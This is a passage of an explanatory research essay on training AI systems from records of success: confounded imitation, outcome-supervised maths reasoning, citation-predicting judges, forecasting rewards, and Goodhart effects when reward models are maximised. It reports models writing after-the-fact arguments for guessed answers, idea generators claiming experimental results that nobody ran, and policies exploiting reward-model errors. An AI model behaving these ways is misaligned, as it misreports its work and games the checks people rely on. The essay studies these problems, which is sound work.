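| Original policy | 90% | 66% |
| After pooling throws for both bins | 50% | 50% |
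| After imitating throws that landed in the requested bin | 70% | 58% |
| After imitating only throws that were aimed at that bin and hit it | 95.5% | 68.2% |

Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the one that produced the training data. For the relabelled data, that is the pooled policy, and the new policy's 58% success rate beats its 50%. The new policy is worse than the original policy because pooling discards the information about which bin the robot was aiming at. In the last row, which keeps that information, the success rate rises above 66%.

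Collecting more throws would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Repeating the process would not help either. The two tasks are mirror images, so pooling their throws would again give half left and half right each time. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in some cases, repeated rounds make a policy worse and worse.

Their remedy is to train another model on the pooled actions without giving it the outcomes. Dividing the imitation model's probabilities by this model's removes the effect of pooling, and multiplying by the original policy's probabilities restores what the robot had already learned. When the left bin is requested, a left throw gets 0.9 × 0.7/0.5 and a right throw gets 0.1 × 0.3/0.5. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives 95.5% and 4.5%, as in the last row.

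Pooling isn't always harmful. If tasks call for similar actions, it gives the learner more examples to learn from, and if they never lead to the same situations, it has no effect. On a set of standard goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers changed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62% when they made some goals more common. The standard tasks may therefore have made simple imitation look safer than it would be on less balanced data.

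### When the record leaves out what the old policy knew

The developers of the throwing robot could keep the intended bin in their data. In other cases, the behaviour policy depends on something nobody recorded. Russo's theory assumes that each action depends only on the recorded situation and chance, and the guarantee can fail without this assumption.

In a constructed example, a clinic sees equal numbers of easy and hard cases and gives each patient treatment A or B. Treatment B succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, and A's success rate is 5 percentage points lower in both. The doctors can tell how hard a case is, and they choose A for 90% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, perhaps because A is cheaper and they save B for the patients who worry them most. The clinic records each treatment and its result, but not the difficulty of the case.

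| Treatment | Success in easy cases | Success in hard cases | Success in the record | Success if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 5% | 77% | 45% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |

The doctors use each treatment half the time, and 47.5% of their patients do well. In the record, A appears far better than B because A mostly went to easy cases. A learner that can't see difficulty raises the probability of A to

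0.5 × 0.77/0.475 = 0.81

This policy gives A to 81% of easy cases and 81% of hard ones. Its true success rate is

0.81 × 0.45 + 0.19 × 0.50 = 0.459

Success conditioning lowered the success rate from 47.5% to 45.9%, even though it used every success in an unlimited and accurate record. Always choosing B would have given 50%.

The usual signs of improvement are also misleading here. The χ² divergence between the old and new policies is 0.39, which by Russo's identity would mean a relative improvement of 39%, so the clinic would expect a success rate of about 66%. That figure comes from the success rates of the patients who happened to receive each treatment. As with the club in the first section, these rates differ from P(success | do(treatment)).

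If the record included difficulty, the learner could update the policy separately for easy and hard cases. The probability of A would fall from 90% to 89.5% in easy cases and from 10% to 5.3% in hard ones. The guarantee would hold again, but overall success would rise only from 47.5% to 47.6%.

New data would help too, if the clinic could accept the risk of collecting them. The new policy ignores difficulty, so its record would show the true success rates of 45% for A and 50% for B. Each further round of success conditioning on fresh data would shift the policy towards B, but it would take 14 rounds to bring A back down to half of all cases. A learner that kept using the doctors' record would never learn that B was better.

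Difficulty is a confounder that the record leaves out. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally assume that there are no unmeasured confounders. That assumption is reasonable when a learner chooses its own actions, but a learner that only observes someone else has no control over how that person chose.

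### Imitating an expert who knows more

A hidden factor can mislead a model even when it imitates every action, not only the successful ones. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down when the weather forecast leads them to expect ice. A self-driving car trained on their driving doesn't have the forecast. If it uses its own recent speed as a clue, it may treat going fast as evidence that there is no ice. That inference was reliable in the training data because the drivers knew about the ice, but the car's own speed carries no such information because the car chose it without the forecast.

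*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion, because the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. Vuorio and colleagues demonstrate it with a game of five levers. One lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which is best, so it starts by pulling one at random.

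Suppose that first pull pays nothing. The lever had a 20% chance of being the best, and the failure should reduce this to

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.077

But an imitator trained simply to continue the expert's sequences also counts the pull itself as evidence, since the expert usually pulled the best lever. Its estimate is

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.333

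The naive imitator therefore pulls the same lever again with a probability of 27%, even though the lever has just failed, compared with 14% for an imitator that learned only from the payout. In simulations by Vuorio and colleagues, the naive imitator tended to repeat its early choices, while the other came to behave like the expert.

The better imitator treats its past actions as interventions, like the do(member) calculation for the club. Vuorio and colleagues' practical method learns this kind of policy using extra data from the imitator's own exploration. They also prove that the expert's record alone can be enough, but only under strong assumptions, such as infinitely long demonstrations in which every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. The delusion doesn't arise if no hidden factor affects the expert's actions, and it matters less if the results of actions quickly reveal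 what the expert knew.

Some hidden factors are unknown even to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) considers lasting disturbances, such as wind, that affect both the recorded situations and actions. Simple imitation can amplify a disturbance because the model learns it as if it were part of the expert's intended behaviour. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both hidden factors the expert can observe and those the expert can't. It notes that if the noise can be correlated across all time steps, nobody can separate it from the expert's intentions without further assumptions.

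Developers may be able to find out in advance whether imitation could work. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test that uses a diagram of which factors affect which others, including hidden ones. If the diagram passes, a learner can match the expert's performance despite seeing less than the expert did. If it fails, the demonstration data may still make imitation possible. But developers have to draw the diagram themselves, and the clinic could only have drawn it correctly if someone had known that its doctors chose treatments by difficulty.

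## What do language models learn from answers, citations and forecasts that turned out well?

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers can then train it further on a record of success, such as the correct answers to maths problems, papers' citation counts or the events that followed a forecast. These labels are easy to collect because textbooks, citation databases and newspapers already contain them. But bad reasoning can produce the right answer, a weak paper on a popular topic can attract citations, and a careless forecast can come true.

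### Right answers from bad arguments

To train a model on maths, developers usually have it attempt each problem several times, writing out some reasoning and then a final answer. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. This method, called outcome supervision, reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any mistakes in the reasoning, just as success conditioning does. Process supervision rewards the individual steps instead.

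*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes a loophole in outcome supervision. A model earns the same reward however it reaches the correct answer, so it can guess or recall the answer and then write a plausible argument that played no part in finding it.

How often this happens depends partly on how easily a bad argument can reach the right answer. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, c the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and g the chance that an unsound one does. Then

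share of correct answers with unsound reasoning = (1 − s)g / (sc + (1 − s)g)

In a hypothetical example, 40% of attempts use sound reasoning, and 90% of those get the right answer. If the question is yes or no and unsound attempts are right half the time, 45% of the correct answers come from unsound reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and unsound attempts pick one at random, that share falls to about 0.2%.

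In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model checked models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that they hardly ever reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. But when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why, they often chose correctly and gave a flawed explanation. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model built for such comparisons.

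A model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning even when a question has many possible answers. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models answered 117 of 146 olympiad-type problems correctly, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers. In one group of 31 problems, none of the 13 correct answers had a sound argument.

At this level, a model can get the right answer without a sound argument by working out a few small cases, spotting the pattern and giving the general formula without proving it, so g may be far higher than one in a thousand. The human checkers also marked incomplete arguments as unsound. The two studies are therefore compatible, but they show that the rate depends heavily on the problems and on how strict the checker is. Newer models may do better.

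Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, found that models trained only on final answers to grade-school problems got about as many right as models trained on the steps. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. A reward model is trained to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. The researchers' best system had faulty reasoning behind 3.4% of its correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

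Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used reward models to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Labels on steps can therefore help find right answers, but the test counted only final answers, so it didn't measure how often the chosen arguments were sound.

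Reward models that score reasoning steps can still end up following the final answer. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted attempts by whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was correct. Two step-scoring reward models, like ordinary outcome rewards, gave correct answers with invalid reasoning about as much reward as correct answers with valid reasoning. Attempts with valid reasoning but a wrong answer got little more reward than attempts with neither valid reasoning nor a correct answer.

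Rewarding steps has its own problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model, with half a billion parameters, often contradicted itself when it was rewarded only for its steps, perhaps because each step could look plausible even when the steps were inconsistent with each other. When the same model was rewarded only for its answers, it made mistakes in derivations and arithmetic. Combining the two rewards produced fewer severe errors, although these results may not hold for large models.

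Another approach is to reward a model when its answer depends on its reasoning, which developers can test by deleting some of the steps and checking whether the answer changes. According to *CRoS* (2026), models trained this way tend to write less informative reasoning, so their answers become more like guesses, which change easily whatever the developers delete. In a related approach, developers insert mistakes into the reasoning and reward the model if its answer changes. Models trained with this reward explored less and corrected themselves less often, which made them easier to mislead rather than better at reasoning.

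### Random rewards that raised test scores

A rise in test scores after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the labels. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

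A random reward has no connection with what the model wrote, so on average it should not favour any way of answering. The researchers traced its effect to clipping, a common limit on how far one training step can change the model. In practice, clipping strengthened habits the model already had, such as writing out its reasoning as computer code. That model was more accurate when it reasoned in code, and the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to more than 90%. Spurious rewards often did little for models from other families.

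In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued instead that the Qwen model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 test questions before. Given the first 60% of each question, it completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, but it could not do this for newer problems. When the researchers generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady gains.

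Memorised questions and useful habits could both have contributed to the original result. In either case, the random reward could only have brought out something the model already had. Before crediting a label with an improvement, developers should therefore repeat the training with an uninformative reward and see how much of the improvement remains.

### Papers that others cite

People want sound and useful research, but a citation shows only that another author mentioned the paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat citations as the research community's verdict and define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations. This definition makes the proxy label and the target outcome the same, so a test against citations can't reveal a gap between them.

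The model Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. It is rewarded in training when it is right. The training data contain 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same time. One has at least 8 more citations than the other, and the difference is at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total.

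In the tests, the model sees each pair of papers in both orders and must choose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for the most accurate version of the judge, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers held back from training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
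| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The result for 2025 papers is the most persuasive, because the training data stopped in 2024. The underlying language model may have been trained on text about the 2025 papers that appeared before its release, but accuracy was still 81.4% on papers that appeared afterward. But the citation counts date from July 2026, so even the oldest of these papers had only about 18 months to collect citations. Early citations may reflect current interest more than lasting value.

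The peer-review result suggests that the judge learned something broader than citation habits. But the test compared submissions from the top and bottom tenths of the ratings, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so it doesn't show that the judge can tell good papers from slightly better ones. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main citation test without special training for the task, so a strong general model already had most of the information needed to predict citations.

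Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judge relied only on famous people or fashionable fields. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. In another set of 245 pairs, both papers had similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points for the two models they tested, so a well-known author or a broad topic can't fully explain the improvement.

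These controls don't rule out narrower cues. Two papers can share an author and subfield, but one may report stronger results, use a more fashionable method or come from a larger project. In one example from 2025, the judge correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would get more citations than a paper on a tool for extracting information from text. The influence of the Gemini brand was part of its written reasoning. That is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but a famous brand doesn't make a research idea better.

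Some of what the judge learned also depends on the field. When Tong and colleagues trained a separate version only on computer science, its accuracy on physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. The gap between the two versions should have been smaller if the judge had mainly learned general signs of good research, although the computer-science version also had far fewer pairs to learn from.

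### Popular topics and good ideas

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that comparing papers with different aims makes a model sensitive to surface cues, such as how authors phrase their results or how popular the topic is. They give this objection as a reason for their own design, but do not test it on Scientific Judge in the main experiments.

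A paper's citation count depends partly on how many people work on its topic. Suppose 100 research groups work on one topic and 10 on another. A good paper is cited by 20% of the groups in its topic, and a poor one by 5%. A poor paper on the popular topic gets 5 citations, while a good paper on the less popular one gets 2. A model that predicts citations accurately must score the poor paper higher. Comparing papers within a subfield helps only to the extent that its topics are equally popular.

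Some developers don't try to remove this effect. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts a paper's citations over five years from its title, abstract and date. Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust the counts for field, because the standard field labels are coarse and the model can learn about fields from the text. The rank correlation between the model's predictions and the true counts was 0.62 for papers from 2021. Using unadjusted counts is reasonable for forecasting citations, but a developer who uses such a model to choose research topics may be rewarding topics for the size of their audience.

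Kale and colleagues used a language model to split each computer-science paper into a research goal and a proposed idea, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five levels of impact. Their reward model read the goal and the idea and picked the right level 48.0% of the time. GPT-5, without special training, was right 27.7% of the time, and random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

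Leaving out the results removes one of the cues they worried about, and showing the goal makes it possible to judge whether an idea suits its purpose. But each paper still supplies only one goal and one idea, so the reward model can learn to predict more citations for a popular goal without learning which of two ideas would serve that goal better. Giving it only the goal, or pairing the goal with another paper's idea, would show how much it relies on the goal's popularity.

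Their next step partly avoids the problem. To train an idea generator, they had it write four ideas for the same goal and reinforced those that the reward model scored higher. A popular goal raises all four scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An idea that uses a fashionable method could still have an advantage.

### Ideas that nobody carried out

Tong and colleagues also trained an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It generates several ideas for each paper. Scientific Judge then compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

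Three other language models then compared the trained generator's ideas with ideas it had produced before training. By majority vote, the trained version's ideas won 81.5% of the time. They won 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a judge that had not been trained on citations. The resulting generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons. An unchanged generator would win about 50%, so 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement appeared without citation labels. The labels seem to have helped, but most of the improvement came from writing what an ordinary language model already preferred.

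The vote is also close to the training objective, because the three evaluating models were asked which paper has the higher citation count, as the judge was during training. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of real papers, so it is a reasonable way to predict citations for abstracts that describe finished work.

The generated abstracts don't describe finished work. In one published example, the generator proposed a training method and wrote that experiments had shown it to be more precise and more varied in its solutions, though nobody had run any experiments. The model also made up results before it was trained with the citation reward, so the reward did not cause this behavior. But an evaluator who reads only the abstract can't tell a promising idea from an impressive false claim.

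The generator that Kale and colleagues trained also produced made-up results, even though they had tried to keep results out of its training data. When asked for a way to detect fake faces, it described a nonexistent system as having "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets".

Kale and colleagues evaluated their generator by having three language models compare each of its ideas with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after it. GPT-4.1 judged 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 judged only 19.9% impactful. Both still rated these ideas above the ones from before training, so the improvement is more believable than either percentage.

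An intermediate version, trained only to imitate the ideas in published papers, did worse than the original model by majority vote, at 26.6%. Its training papers came from every level of impact, so the training did not favour highly cited ones.

Neither study tests whether the proposed ideas succeed when someone carries them out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a sample, which would be useful because an idea can look better than it turns out to be. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from people and from a language model. Once reviewers could see the finished projects, their ratings of the model's ideas fell by more than their ratings of the human ideas. A generator trained on citations might do better, but the evidence so far shows only that other models rate its ideas favorably.

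### Forecasts that came true

Forecasting questions can be labeled once their outcomes are known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Their software collected news up to a certain date and wrote yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model saw only the earlier news and gave a probability. Another language model then read later news to find out what had happened.

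Even a perfectly recorded outcome is a noisy label for the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. In the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.36, so the worse forecaster gets the better score. A model trained on only that outcome would learn to favor the worse forecast.

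The better forecaster has a lower average squared error, 0.21 compared with 0.22. But the gap varies so much from event to event that the average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent events of this kind. Many real questions aren't independent, since one election or market crash can settle dozens at once.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they state the true probability. The average squared error, or Brier score, is one such rule, as the calculation in the first section showed. Turtel and colleagues used another in training, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Both rules penalize confident mistakes heavily.

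If developers reward only correct guesses, training doesn't encourage a model to report its confidence accurately, because a correct guess gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model's stated probabilities were so poor that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero.

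A proper scoring rule can discourage a model from trying hard questions. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right and it states a probability q, the reward that Chandak and colleagues adapted from the Brier score averages

2pq − q²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance of being right, p, and its value is then p². For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, that is 0.0025, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for each correct answer raises the average to p + p², or 0.0525 in this example, and the average is still highest when q equals p. With that change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy improved.

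A proper scoring rule doesn't measure the reasoning behind a forecast. Two models that forecast 70% for the same event get the same score, even if one studied the evidence and the other copied a betting market. Yes-or-no questions reward bad reasoning more often, as in the maths example, because a guess is right half the time. Chandak and colleagues chose written answers partly for this reason.

### What the improved scores could mean

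Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, scored 0.211. These gains are substantial, but the model started with almost no skill, since forecasting 50% for every question would score 0.25.

Some of the gain came from better calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Before training, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.22. The square of this gap, 0.047, is a rough minimum for how much poor calibration added to its Brier score. Correcting the probabilities could therefore have lowered the score to about 0.20 without making the model any better at telling which events would happen.

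A skewed set of questions can also make a forecaster look good. If 20% of the questions resolve as yes, someone who always forecasts 20% gets a Brier score of 0.16 without reading any of them. A constant forecast could match the trained model's 0.179 on Metaculus only if one of the two outcomes occurred in at most about 23% of the questions. Turtel and colleagues compare their model with other models but not with a constant forecast, which would be easy to add.

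The way developers collect outcomes can create such a skew. Suppose 300 of 1,000 possible events happen, and later news settles 90% of the questions about those events but only 50% of the others. If developers discard the unsettled questions, the labels are again selective, and 270 of the remaining 620 questions, or 44%, resolve as yes. A model trained on them would learn to overestimate how often events happen, and a test set built the same way wouldn't reveal the error. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that their software can't settle with confidence, but they test on Metaculus questions that people wrote independently, which gives some protection against this error.

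A question set may also concentrate on a few subjects. Chandak and colleagues note that forecasting markets all have too many questions about American politics, and that each has its own speciality, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. A model can do well on one of these specialities by learning how often prices move or favourites win, which may not help it forecast anything else.

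Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, show why simple comparisons matter. They trained a model to search for evidence and forecast events on Polymarket. It learned from 2,113 questions that had already been settled. On 265 later questions, the Brier scores were:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 |
| 50% for every question | 0.250 |
| Trained model | 0.254 |
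| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 |

The researchers report that their model finished ahead of every leading model they tested, at about 5% of the cost. Its average score was the best, but a lead of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance, and all of these models did worse than always forecasting 50%. The researchers made the questions hard by leaving out those where the market was already nearly certain. Training did improve the model's calibration, and it raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to almost all.

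This test withheld the market price from the models. When they were given the price, their scores moved to between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own score. A test that included the price would mostly have measured how well they copied other people's forecasts.

### When the answer leaks

A model can seem to predict an event because it already has information about it. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events were settled after their model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues, who used smaller models from the same family, point out that the developer never published a cutoff date and that the models give inconsistent dates when asked. They therefore tested only events from May 2025 onwards, after the models' release in April. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February. The untrained model had the same information, so that information can't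 fully explain why it scored lower, but training might have taught the model to use it.

A forecasting question can contain its own answer. When Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles, more than 40% of the selected questions included the exact answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on questions with the leaks removed made it better, and it did better still with all the filters applied, using only 10,000 questions.

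Later information is harder to remove from search engine results. A newspaper may update an article after its publication date, and the order of results can reflect what people later found important. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly copies of news sites and excluded articles from the last month before a question was settled. On 302 later questions, the stated probabilities of their 8-billion-parameter model scored better than those of an open model with 120 billion parameters. Some leakage may remain because newspapers report certain events late, so an earlier article could give away the answer.

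Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web but used three filters. They blocked forecasting sites, removed pages with late dates and had another language model look for indirect clues to the result. Filters like these cannot be guaranteed to catch everything, since an undated page may have been written by someone who knew the result.

The surest protection is to make the forecast before the event. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. It stores a model's searches and forecasts in the evening, collects the outcomes the next evening and trains the model on the results. They report that three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

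Outcomes that haven't happened yet can't leak, but the daily cycle limits what the model can learn. Each question must be one that a website will settle by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. If the website publishes no usable result, the system doesn't score the question. Skill at such questions may not carry over to events that take years, and checking whether it does would also take years.

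## What happens when a learned score of success is maximised?

A score can be accurate enough for forecasting and still be a poor guide to action. An employer who ranks applicants by a learned score interviews only those at the top. In a method called best-of-N, a language model writes many answers to a question and the user sees only the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers can also train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, as they did with the idea generators rewarded for predicted citations. In all these cases, the score's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the few applicants or answers that score highest.

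A measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. This can happen even if nobody adapts to the score, because choosing the cases with the highest scores also favours cases that the score overestimates.

### Why the top score is usually too high

In a constructed example, every item has a true value V and a score S = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. An item that scores 4 could have a value of 4 and no error, a value of 0 and an error of 4, or some other combination. The likelihood of a value v together with an error of 4 − v is proportional to

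exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(4 − v)²/2) = exp(−4) × exp(−(v − 2)²)

This is highest at v = 2 and falls away equally on both sides, so the expected true value is 2. In general, for normal values and errors with mean 0,

expected value given score s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

The errors average zero over all items, so a test on typical items would find no bias. But the best-scoring of 100 items has an average score of 3.5 and an average value of only 1.8. With 1,000 items to choose from, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from more items increases the overestimate, but it still gives a better item on average.

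An employer who knew the two variances could halve every score to make the scores right on average without changing the ranking. If a model had perfectly learned the average outcome for each combination of features, its scores would already include this correction. But the correction works only for items from the same mix as those in the historical record, and such records seldom contain many examples of extreme scores.

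### When a very high score means almost nothing

The result changes if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

If the values are still normally distributed but the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling a large x divides the chance of an error above x by about eight.

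| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an item that scores 20 is probably worse than one that scores 3. A true value above 10 is practically impossible, but about one item in 1,000 has an error above 10. A very high score therefore almost certainly comes from a very large error and is weak evidence of the item's true value.

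Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected value of the selected items falls back to the average for all items. The proof assumes that value and error are independent, that the value has a finite mean, and that large values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. The errors must also meet a condition slightly stronger than having heavy tails, which is roughly that when two errors add up to a very large number, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it.

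A related result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then train a language model to raise its score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the new model's probability of output x and Q(x) is the original model's.

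Suppose one output in a billion scores 1,000 and the average score is near zero. A model that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original model. If instead one output in a trillion scores 10,000, writing those outputs 0.1% of the time raises the average by the same amount at a KL divergence of only 0.02. The other 99.9% of outputs are like the original model's, so the average true value hardly changes unless the rare outputs are extraordinarily good or bad.

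Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, with or without independence, but training may not find them. Developers could also prevent the problem by capping the reward, although this can cause harm too. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

The outlook is much better if the errors have light tails and are independent of value. If value also has no upper limit, developers can make it as high as they like by weakening the penalty. To find out which case applies, the researchers tested two open reward models on sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), and one of them also on 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. A search for exceptional sequences also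 found nothing worrying. A model that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence to about 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and newer reward models could differ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) had already found that training too hard against a small reward model lowers true performance. That shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because some features that raise the score also make the output worse.

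### How a small average error can hide a large loss

This made-up example uses the same normal values and errors as before, except that one output in 1,000 is a trick that scores 10 and has a true value of −2. The table shows what happens when a developer generates a number of outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Outputs to choose from | Average score of the chosen output | Average true value of the chosen output |
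|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

As the number of outputs to choose from grows, the highest score keeps rising, but the true value of the output with that score peaks at about 70 outputs and then falls sharply. An ordinary test on random pairs of outputs would barely reveal the flaw. The score picks the better output about 75% of the time, and only 0.2% of pairs include a trick, so giving tricks appropriately low scores would change this accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet the same correction would raise the true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs from −0.4 to 2.3.

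*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit of this kind. The reward model's error is measured by ε², its average squared error on the original model's outputs. Regret is how much less true reward the chosen policy earns than a good alternative policy. Coverage, C, is how many times more likely an output is under the alternative than under the original model, averaged over the alternative's outputs. If the alternative always writes one output that the original model writes 1% of the time, C is 100.

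For any selection method and any achievable limit on C of at least 16, they show that there are cases where

regret ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²)

With C at 100 and ε at 0.1, the regret is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an extreme case, a reward model could be wrong by a full point on the rarest 1% of outputs, right about all the others, and still have an average squared error of only 0.01. If the good outputs are in that 1%, the score contains no usable information about them.

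The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how well accuracy predicts performance in practice. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten reward models from one language model by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect scores. Across these 90 pairs, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and the true performance it led to was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the language model more aggressively.

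Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The true correlation may be even weaker, because Wen and colleagues reversed labels at random, whereas human raters tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake.

Accuracy also depends on which outputs a developer tests. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmarks can mislead when their answers differ from those of the model being trained. When Wen and colleagues tested with answers from the model they were about to train, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose to 0.65 for PPO. But those answers came from the model before training, so the test couldn't include anything it learned to write later. For PPO, testing whether the reward model could tell the best answers from middling ones helped more.

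### A correlation that breaks when someone relies on it

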